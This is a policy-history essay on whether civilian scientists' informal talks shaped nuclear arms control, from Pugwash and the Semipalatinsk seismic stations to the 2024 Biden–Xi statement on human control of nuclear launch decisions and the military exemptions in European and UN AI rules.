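The experts reported in August that a workable system was possible. The United States and Britain then offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31, according to *Test Ban Talks* (1958), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. Diplomats also opened negotiations on October 31.

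The second conference, on preventing surprise attack, ran in Geneva from November 10 to December 18. Former defense officials, diplomats and military officers had a much larger role in it. William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the Americans, and Vasily Kuznetsov, a first deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet side. The Western experts wanted to study what inspectors and aircraft could observe, while the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss troop cuts in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The two sides left without agreeing on a report.

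The two conferences differed in their tasks as well as their members, so their results do not by themselves show that scientists succeed where officers fail. The first dealt with seismic waves, which can be measured, while no instrument could settle the second's question of how many American troops should be in Germany. Adding officers did not help the second conference, but replacing them with physicists would probably not have saved it.

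Even on seismology, the agreement did not last. After new American tests in October 1958, scientists met again in late 1959 and disagreed about how large a seismic signal a given explosion produces. Where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the explosion's yield in kilotons, the two sides proposed:

- American scientists: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet scientists: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Weaker earthquakes are far more common than stronger ones, so the American scientists expected about 25,000 earthquakes a year that could be confused with such a test. The Soviet scientists eventually put the number at 3,000, and a lower number meant fewer inspections on Soviet soil.

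Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Barth also found no evidence that the Soviet scientists argued in bad faith. The data left room for honest disagreement, and each side interpreted them in the way that suited its government. This seriously weakens the idea that scientists from rival countries can set politics aside because they share a technical language.

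### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

The Pugwash conferences were closer to today's unofficial AI talks. The first brought 22 scientists from ten countries to a Nova Scotia fishing village in July 1957. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the organizers' rules were to invite scientists as individuals, hold the discussions in private and publish a statement afterward.

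In practice the scientists were less independent than this suggests. China's government controlled its delegation, and the State Department at one point barred some American government advisers from bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). Other American members kept in close touch with the White House, partly because doing so made foreign colleagues take them more seriously.

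At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations, later called "black boxes", on the nuclear powers' territory. With data from these stations, an international commission would need very few inspections. Several of the six scientists knew military programs well. Igor Tamm had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Lev Artsimovich had worked on separating uranium for the Soviet bomb project. Richard Leghorn had founded a company that designed cameras for the first American spy satellites.

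The Soviet government took up the idea within three months. On December 19, Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three black boxes and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy welcomed the offer of inspections but pointed out that the American signatories were not seismologists and had acted as private citizens. Deniability worked as intended here, because Khrushchev could adopt the scientists' idea without Kennedy being bound by it.

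Informal contacts also caused a damaging misunderstanding. In October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met Fedorov, a friend from Pugwash, in Washington. Wiesner said that if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably reduce its demand for 12 a year. Khrushchev apparently concluded from this conversation, and from another with an American ambassador, that three would be enough. By his own account, he persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three, and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for eight to ten. A frank remark by a well-connected scientist can be mistaken for an offer, and this danger increases with the scientist's access.

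The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspections. The Pugwash proposal had helped revive talks on a complete ban, but those talks failed. Jacobson and Stein also point to the Cuban missile crisis, protests against atmospheric testing, and how little both countries still had to learn from such tests compared with before, as reasons for the treaty.

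In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista gives the scientists more credit, using Soviet archives to trace how their ideas reached the leadership. In a 1972 report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, linked its proposals to six agreements, including the 1963 treaty. But Evangelista notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, so the report is better evidence that the scientists kept their government informed than that they changed its policy.

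There is a stronger case that civilian meetings influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. American participants had worked to convince Soviet colleagues, who at first disagreed, that such defenses could weaken deterrence by making retaliation less certain. The meetings seem to have helped change minds on this central military question.

Skeptics object to both the scientists' aims and the claims made for their influence. The historian Mark Kramer called the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and Pugwash's pursuit of it, "deeply misguided". That criticism would apply even if Pugwash had been highly influential, since scientists can persuade a government to do something unwise. Other observers think such groups had almost no effect and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War. Kraft and colleagues explain that the question is hard to settle because many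 of the records are still classified and informal advice leaves few traces. There is good evidence that Pugwash carried ideas into governments, but weaker evidence that governments acted because of them.

### The seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

In 1986 scientists installed monitoring equipment near a nuclear test site. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration had declined to join. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly monitor both countries' test sites.

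The scientists needed permission from both governments, even though the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy, had said when suggesting something similar earlier, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Velikhov spent a weekend seeking government approval before signing. The American group's chairman used contacts in the Reagan administration to speed up permission to ship the seismometers.

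American seismologists, recruited largely through the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, reached Kazakhstan on July 9. They and colleagues from a Soviet geophysics institute began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, which made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the stations were at first important politically, because they showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners monitor one of its most secret places.

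In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American nuclear tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The law also required talks on a complete ban. Governments concluded those talks in 1996, but the resulting treaty has still not entered into force. Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events and naturally think the events mattered. The timing suggests that the stations helped win the House vote but cannot alone explain the later law.

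Later projects relied even more on official help. American negotiators had argued that nobody could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. Civilians had the idea of testing this, but only a navy could supply the missile, so in July 1989, with Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed a nuclear-armed cruiser, the *Slava*, for a day. A Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter picked up a warhead from as far as 70 meters away.

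### What the successful go-betweens had in common

| Case | Main participants | Route to government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-detection conference, 1958 | Government, university and weapons scientists; a Soviet diplomat | Governments appointed them | An agreed report that led to negotiations |
| Surprise-attack conference, 1958 | Diplomats, officers, defense experts and scientists | Governments appointed them | No agreement |
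| Pugwash, 1957–1963 | Scientists invited as individuals | Science advisers and the Soviet Academy | Ideas for a complete test ban, which failed; uncertain influence on the 1963 treaty |
| Semipalatinsk stations, 1986 | Seismologists, physicists and an environmental group | Velikhov's access to Gorbachev; American contacts in the administration and Congress | Monitoring near a test site; support for a later moratorium |

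The scientists who achieved the most had usually advised a government or worked on weapons. Wolfgang Panofsky, who argued the American side in 1959, later belonged to a committee of American scientists whose arms control meetings helped prepare Velikhov for this work. Brown became secretary of defense in 1977. At a 1991 workshop, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons physicist and deputy minister, that uranium from surplus warheads could fuel power stations. Over the next two decades, American reactors used fuel made from 500 tons of this uranium. Neff's idea needed someone like Mikhailov, who understood both the warheads and the ministry that owned them.

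These examples support excluding generals from the talks more than they support excluding defense knowledge. Scientists with military experience could judge whether a proposal was realistic and explain it to the officials who decided. The scientists also needed leaders who wanted an agreement. Gorbachev had already stopped testing when the Americans arrived with their seismometers. Kennedy and Khrushchev, however, could not agree on inspections even though both wanted a complete ban.

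### Whether AI scientists have comparable access

Evangelista explains the scientists' influence by how each country was governed. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave a few of them privileged access, and a leader who accepted their advice could impose it. American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. In 2023 Evangelista asked whether Chinese scientists have such access, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment opposed it, but left both questions open.

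Leading AI scientists can reach powerful civilians, as the IDAIS sessions and Geoffrey Hinton's meetings in China showed. No public account shows any of them advising the PLA on targeting or nuclear warning, or playing a role like Velikhov's. Contacts with foreigners also carry less weight than they did for Soviet scientists, who brought home rare information from meeting Americans. Chinese and American experts meet far more often.

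Governments built the bomb, so its leading experts had often worked inside military programs. Edelman points out that AI, by contrast, came mainly from private companies, with help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it. A leading AI researcher may therefore never have seen how an army uses a model. The closest equivalent to Harold Brown would be an engineer at a defense laboratory who tests military AI. The IDAIS rosters list nobody from such a laboratory, and the military-university staff involved in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are mainly scholars.

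AI scientists also lack a tool like the seismometer, which can detect an underground explosion in another country. Nuclear scientists gained part of their influence by offering leaders a way to check a rival's promise. A change to targeting software sends no signal across borders, so AI scientists can offer a similar check only if they find something outsiders can measure.

### Do civilian talks give cover to military programs?

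Critics of Pugwash accused it of being a communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served the West. The equivalent charge against AI talks is that governments can use them to look responsible, discussing terrorists and rogue chatbots while their armies build whatever they like.

The 1963 treaty shows how this can happen. Public alarm about radioactive fallout, then the shared civilian risk, had pushed both governments toward a ban. They moved tests underground, which removed much of the cause for alarm, and went on developing weapons for decades. Barth calls the next limit, a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, a marginal restriction.

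Rejecting the partial test ban would have left more fallout in the air without stopping underground testing, because the governments had already failed to agree on inspections. Similarly, refusing to discuss AI-designed pathogens until the PLA and the Pentagon join the talks would leave everyone exposed to those pathogens without removing AI from any weapon.

The objection is stronger when a statement leaves its scope unclear. The 1963 treaty listed the places where it banned nuclear tests, and its preamble committed the three original signatories to seek an end to all such tests, so the work was clearly unfinished. The IDAIS statements do not mention military systems, so a government that applied them only to companies could appear to have acted on all AI. Adding a sentence saying that military uses remain unresolved would make that harder.

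## AI in nuclear command: did outside ideas reach those in charge?

Supporters of civilian talks can cite one apparent success on a purely military subject. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi declared that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had also agreed on. If the presidents took it from the scholars, an idea from people with no authority reached the two leaders who commanded the weapons. Skeptics reply that the American government had announced the same policy two years earlier, and that the presidents' statement does not cover most of the work of nuclear command.

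### What the two governments announced in Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and each government published its own account. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), China's account in English from its Ministry of Commerce, has the same wording, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

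The Chinese original, which Han and Yang wrote for the state news agency, reads "应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定". Its natural meaning matches the English, but the grammar also allows a reading in which the two countries uphold an existing decision that humans control nuclear use. A short English notice, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), removes the doubt by specifying human control "instead of AI".

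The American and Chinese accounts differ more in what surrounds the nuclear sentence. In the American account, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and to address the risks of AI systems. The Chinese accounts include neither point, so the nuclear sentence is the only commitment on military AI from that meeting that both governments published.

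Han and Yang write that the senior party official Cai Qi, Foreign Minister Wang Yi "and others" accompanied Xi. Neither of the two men named is a military officer.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters the same day. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan called the agreement the first such statement by the two countries but saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field. By this account, the agreement was valuable partly because it showed that the two countries could agree, which is a smaller claim than saying it changed how either country runs its forces.

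### Where the principle came from

Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told the Brookings event in January 2025 that agreement on human control of launch decisions had "come to light" in the talks. He said the teams were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but did not say that the presidents had got it from them. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the dialogue, attributed the presidents' agreement to the publication of the glossary.

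The dates make Forrest's version unlikely. The teams published the glossary in August 2024. But according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the two governments must have started work by the autumn of 2023. Drafts of the glossary may have helped the negotiations, but its publication cannot have started them.

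The principle was even older on the American side. In 2021 a commission on AI created by Congress recommended that leading states affirm that only humans can authorize nuclear use. It also recommended that Washington discuss AI and crisis stability with Moscow and Beijing. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the pledges that followed. In June 2022 Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons and urged other nuclear powers to do the same.

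A month later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and described this as consistent with long-standing policy. That October, the US Department of Defense promised in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

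Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when it published that review, so he may have brought the principle from the government into the dialogue, rather than the other way round.

The dialogue seems unlikely to have influenced the three governments' 2022 pledges, though the dates allow it. It began in 2019, and its first set of scenarios included AI and nuclear weapons. But no participant has publicly claimed credit for the pledges, and the governments would probably not have called the policy long-standing if it had been a new idea from a seminar.

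An effect is more likely to be found in China. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, an Associated Press report (Keaten, 2024), Paul Scharre noted that China's military had made no pledge like the American one. By then Chinese scholars had been discussing the subject with Americans for years, and the organizers had been sending summaries to government departments. Someone in Beijing could well have read in one of these summaries that the Americans were serious and that China would give up little by making the same pledge.

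American officials also made the case to Beijing directly. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) described signs that China was receptive even before the two presidents met at Woodside, California, that November. The summit produced no formal talks on AI in nuclear command, but Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that by the following May, Washington had pressed both China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

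Accounts of the official talks in Geneva that month are harder to reconcile. Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* relayed reports that AI's role in nuclear arsenals was probably not on the agenda. Afterward, The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side had met for seven hours and had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. The subject evidently came up, whether or not it was on the agenda. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, treats the Lima sentence as the most significant advance from the official talks.

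In September 2024, two months before Lima, governments at a summit on military AI in Seoul considered a text that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China did not endorse it. In Lima, China accepted a sentence that covered only the nuclear decision itself. It may have objected to the wider wording in Seoul, to something else in that long document, or to joining a text that American allies had promoted. When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now.

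Sullivan later gave two reasons why the short sentence took so long. Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would reveal a difference between Beijing and Moscow. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already favored the restraint for its own reasons. If so, unofficial talks did not need to change either government's policy, but they could still have reassured each government that the other would agree.

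The order of events is therefore enough to test some claims about influence, but not to establish what persuaded Beijing. A Chinese official could have approved the same sentence after reading a report from Tsinghua or after listening to Sullivan. The witnesses also have reasons to favor their own channels. Kahl led the unofficial dialogue. Sullivan conducted the official negotiation and has written that unofficial talks are valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments.

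### The six steps from warning to launch

The decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process, and AI could be used at any point in it. The table compares the Lima sentence with the wider American promise of 2022.

| Step | What people do | What AI might do | Lima sentence | US promise of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Operate satellites and radars that look for missiles | Tell missiles from sunlight, fires and space launches | Not covered | Covered if "critical" |
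| Assessment | Judge whether an attack is real, and how large | Estimate its likelihood and targets | Not covered | Covered if "critical" |
| Advice | Brief the leader on the options | Rank options and predict the enemy's response | Not covered | Covered if "critical" |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons, or refuse | Choose in the leader's place | Covered | Covered |
| Transmission | Authenticate the order and send it to the forces | Check and route messages | Not covered once a person has decided | Covered if "critical" |
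| Launch | Verify the order and fire | Fire without a crew | Covered only if no person gave the order | Covered if "critical" |

The entry for launch obscures a difficult case that the presidents' sentence does not settle. During a crisis, a leader could switch on a system that retaliates by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. If the system determined hours later that both had happened and fired, one government could say that a human made the decision by switching it on, while the other could say that this is exactly what the presidents ruled out.

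The American promise covers more because it includes informing and executing the decision, but it also has gaps. The Pentagon did not list which actions count as critical. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorize its targets. That definition suits missiles better than radar systems. An officer who approves a computer's conclusion with no way to check it might still count as being in the loop.

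### A false alarm with a human in charge

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. The Lima sentence protects the role of the leader whom Petrov's warning would have reached, but not the role of officers like Petrov who assess whether a warning is real.

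Some invented numbers show how an accurate machine can mislead that leader. Suppose warning software examines 10,000 harmless signals a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, which makes one false alarm a year on average. Suppose also that the software never misses a real attack, and that the chance of one in any year is one in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real one:

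Chance that an alarm is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

The designers could truthfully report that their software dismisses 99.99 percent of harmless signals, and a leader who heard that figure might take an alarm as near-certain proof of an attack. In a crisis, a real attack becomes more likely, but unusual signals also become more common because both sides are moving their forces. No country has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train or test the software on.

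Suppose the alarm comes during a conventional war. One side fires a salvo of conventional missiles, and the other side's software labels it a nuclear strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* warns that an American president could have ten minutes between the first warning and the first explosions. The watch officers spend two of those minutes looking at a screen that shows high confidence, then confirm the attack. A second program, using the same data, estimates that the country will lose most of its land-based missiles if it waits. With four minutes left, the president orders a launch, and the crews check the codes and fire.

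If a leader ordered a nuclear launch because of a machine's false warning that an officer had confirmed, a human would still have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. Because the officer confirmed the warning, the American promise of 2022 would arguably be kept too. But the nuclear war would have begun with a machine's mistake. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would not prevent the same error in Beijing, because a leader who believed an attack had begun would see the launch as retaliation.

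The Pentagon addressed part of this problem in its posture review. It wrote that redundant sensors make warnings reliable, that US forces can survive a first attack, and that the country does not depend on launching before the missiles land. It expected a president to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. In the example, radar could expose the mistake by tracking the missiles toward a conventional target. But that protection weakens if one AI program merges satellite and radar data into a single estimate, because the officer can no longer check one source against the other.

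One remedy would be to require that officers see each sensor's data separately before they alert the leader. Only people who run a warning center could say whether officers have time for that, and neither country would be eager to explain its procedures to the other. Another would be a promise not to launch until warheads have landed. This would guard against a false warning from any source and would not need to mention AI.

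### What the sentence can govern

Of the four conditions for an agreement that governs a military use, the statement best satisfies the one on authority, because both presidents could commit their armed forces. But Biden had nine weeks left in office, and Sullivan told reporters that the incoming administration had given no assurances about carrying out the agreement.

The rule covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and any launch that no human ordered. Knowledge of operations mattered little for such a simple rule. If no machine was about to decide on nuclear war, crews could obey it without changing anything they did. The Pentagon had already written a more detailed American version. Public accounts do not reveal whether Chinese leaders consulted the PLA's missile forces. A rule about warning software would depend far more on such advice.

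Neither country can check whether the other complies. Sullivan has pointed out that missiles and warheads have signatures a rival can detect, while algorithms are much harder to count, let alone understand. Neither government's account of the Lima meeting mentions inspections or exchanges of information.

### What happened after Lima

Within weeks, Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The passage that the Arms Control Association quotes applies this principle to transmission and launch, which the Lima sentence mostly omits, but not to warning or advice. Congress had been working on the bill for months before the presidents met, so the law is poor evidence that their statement had any effect.

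In May 2026 the Trump administration reported to a conference on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty that the United States would always keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. The policy had survived a change of president, but it was an American policy that predated the Lima meeting, so the report is not evidence that the administration felt bound by a promise to Beijing.

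China's later statements cover more uses but specify little about what a person must do. None explains, for example, what an officer in a warning center has to check. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government wrote that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. In its account of the September 2026 summit, which Lonergan quotes, it affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The agreement on military decisions that Bessent described followed two months after the summit.

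Other nuclear powers have made similar promises. Russia has declared that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, India has said that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan has said that it supports the principle. The Arms Control Association calls this a broad but loose consensus. As of July 2026, it found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

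Armed forces are interested in AI for the steps that the Lima sentence does not cover. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make them. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are bringing AI into nuclear command. It says the PLA's interests include early warning, command and decision-making for both conventional and nuclear forces.

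The Chinese analysts whom Yuan cites warn that poor or biased data could produce a wrong assessment, that an enemy could tamper with the system, and that leaders would have less time to decide. Their articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists understand how a false alarm could start a war, but weak evidence of what software a Chinese warning center uses. Public information about American systems is not much better. The Arms Control Association writes only that militaries are "potentially" integrating AI into nuclear command.

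Yuan also describes Chinese analysts' fear that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers in surveillance data, so that precise long-range weapons could destroy them. In a crisis, that fear could push Chinese commanders to fire before they lost the chance. No rule about launch decisions would address this danger, because the AI would be part of an intelligence or targeting system and humans would still control every nuclear decision on both sides.

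Several proposals in 2026 aimed to turn the principle into procedures. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler urged the US and Chinese governments to hold working-level talks for experts to settle what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. They also wanted talks between the two militaries to develop principles for military AI more broadly. In the 2022 posture review, the Pentagon had similarly pressed for nuclear discussions with China to include both "military and diplomatic authorities".

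MacCarthy and Schonander make a more modest proposal, in which technical experts would exchange information about risks from AI models without bargaining. They see the Lima sentence as a possible template because each government announced a restraint it already favored. Such talks are easier to start, but they give a government little reason to accept a limit it does not want, which may be the kind of limit that matters for warning software.

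Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Its analysts argued in November 2026 that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. Companies have also published some of their AI standards and testing practices, which negotiators could refer to without exposing a classified program.

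### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Records could show who persuaded Beijing. The organizers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could publish the date when the teams first agreed on the principle and the summaries they sent to government departments. The case for outside influence would be strong if a Tsinghua report recommended the sentence to Chinese leaders before American officials proposed it. If the American proposal came first, the scholars would seem more likely to have helped advance an official idea. The drafts that Sullivan's staff exchanged with Chinese diplomats would show when each phrase appeared and who objected to it. American law lets the public start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, though classified papers may stay closed for much longer. The Chinese files would reveal more but are less likely to be released.

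The best evidence that the statement reached the forces would be a change in military doctrine. If a PLA manual issued after November 2024 newly required a person to check warnings against separate sensors, that would suggest that someone had turned the presidents' statement into instructions for crews, though it would not show where the idea began. An unchanged manual would not prove that the statement had failed, because an army that never planned to let a machine decide would have had no need to change its manual.

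## AI in weapons, targeting and military cyber operations: do civilian agreements apply?

Leaders expect to decide personally on nuclear weapons, so they give up little by promising that a human will decide. They delegate most other military decisions to officers far below them, who choose targets, switch on a ship's defenses and break into enemy networks. Armed forces already use AI for some of this work. An agreement on these decisions matters only if it reaches the officers who make them.

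Supporters of civilian talks expect general AI rules to reach the armed forces eventually, since armies buy models from the same companies as everyone else. Those who want defense officials included reply that civilian negotiators routinely exclude the armed forces from their agreements. The main civilian agreements do exclude them, although the negotiators had better reasons for this than neglect.

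### The exemptions in European law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and can fine companies that break it. Under Article 2(3), which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. A company that builds targeting software only for the French army therefore does not have to produce the risk assessments and records that the act requires from a company selling high-risk software to hospitals.

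The word "exclusively" in the EU AI Act's military and security exemption complicates matters for companies with both civilian and military customers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces lawmakers' explanation of how the exemption works. For example, if a firm sells the same image-recognition system to a police force and an army, it must make the system comply because one of its markets is civilian, but the act does not restrict what the army does with it. If the army later lends its system to a flood rescue team, the rescue work falls under the act. An army that uses a purely civilian product to find targets remains exempt. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military or security purposes, which makes it sound narrower than it is.

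The lawmakers gave two reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the lawmakers considered public international law, which includes the laws of war, a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The second reason is a serious one, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians using any weapon, with or without AI. But those laws don't specify how developers must test software, what records they must keep or when they must report a failure, which are the subjects the AI Act covers in most detail.

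Negotiators settled the exemption only in the final stage of their talks, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site. The article also describes how hard it is to separate national security, which the act exempts, from the public security work of the police, which it covers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, governments "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). The article also excludes national defense entirely, without that condition.

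Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the security clause as a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because a government may still choose to apply the convention to its security agencies. The phrase fits the defense clause better. If the convention covered targeting, governments would have to identify and document the risks of targeting software and, where appropriate, test it before first use. They would also have to give people whose rights the software had seriously affected a way to complain.

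The European Commission (2025) traces the defense clause to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes national defense from the organization's remit. Bringing generals into the negotiations would not have changed that restriction. In this case, the choice of forum excluded the armed forces before anyone chose delegates.

### The exemptions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) without a vote on March 21, 2024. The draft, whose many sponsors included the United States, defined the systems in question as those "in the non-military domain". This definition applies to everything that follows, including calls to test systems before deployment and to stop using any that cannot comply with human rights law. Because the resolution is not binding, excluding military systems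 made little legal difference, but it does mean that nobody can cite the resolution as a standard for armies.

In 2025 governments negotiated the mandate of a UN scientific panel on AI and an accompanying dialogue between governments. A June draft stated that the resolution "does not touch" AI for military purposes. The July draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025), also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. Under the June wording, a panel member might have argued that the resolution's focus did not stop scientists from examining a military example. That argument is much harder to make under the July wording.

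The panel's final mandate excludes military AI. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked the panel for an annual summary report and thematic briefs, and told it not to prescribe policy. The panel can presumably still assess how well a commercial model finds software flaws, and its findings would interest a military cyber command as much as a bank.

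The drafts give no reason for the exclusion. States most likely wanted it because it made agreement easier, and governments' votes on military AI support this. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024. A year later, the United Nations recorded 167 votes for a follow-up and 5 against. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, had reported American and Russian opposition at the committee stage. US delegates said their government would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

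At the same session, 118 states voted to call for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine states that voted against, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions.

The United States has also opposed UN work on non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The panel's mandate already excluded military AI. That exclusion may have helped produce the 2024 consensus, but it did not secure the next administration's support.

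### Summits and declarations on military AI

Some governments had already begun discussing military AI elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, with their defense ministries among the organizers. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's short "call to action". At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer text, but China did not.

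Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third military AI summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4–5, 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 85 countries attended and 35 signed. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation, so a diplomat spoke for China even at a summit on military AI. Li said that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". China evidently did not object to the general idea of responsible use.

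Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily whose analysis Geopolitechs summarizes, thinks Washington wanted to protect its lead and freedom to deploy new systems. In Jin's view, Beijing found phrases such as "responsible use" vague, feared that the rules would lock in a Western advantage, and wanted room to catch up. Jin also says both governments doubted that anyone could verify the rules and considered the declaration too general to be worth signing. This is one journalist's interpretation in a Chinese state newspaper, and Jin judges American motives more harshly than Chinese ones. Jin's reasons are also hard to reconcile, since a declaration too vague to matter would not have constrained either army. The two governments may have worried more about the precedent than the text.

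A few months earlier, the American delegation at the UN had argued in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that reliable AI would give commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield and so reduce unintended harm. If that is right, a rule that delays such systems could lead to more civilian deaths. The claim depends on the systems being reliable, which testing standards are meant to establish.

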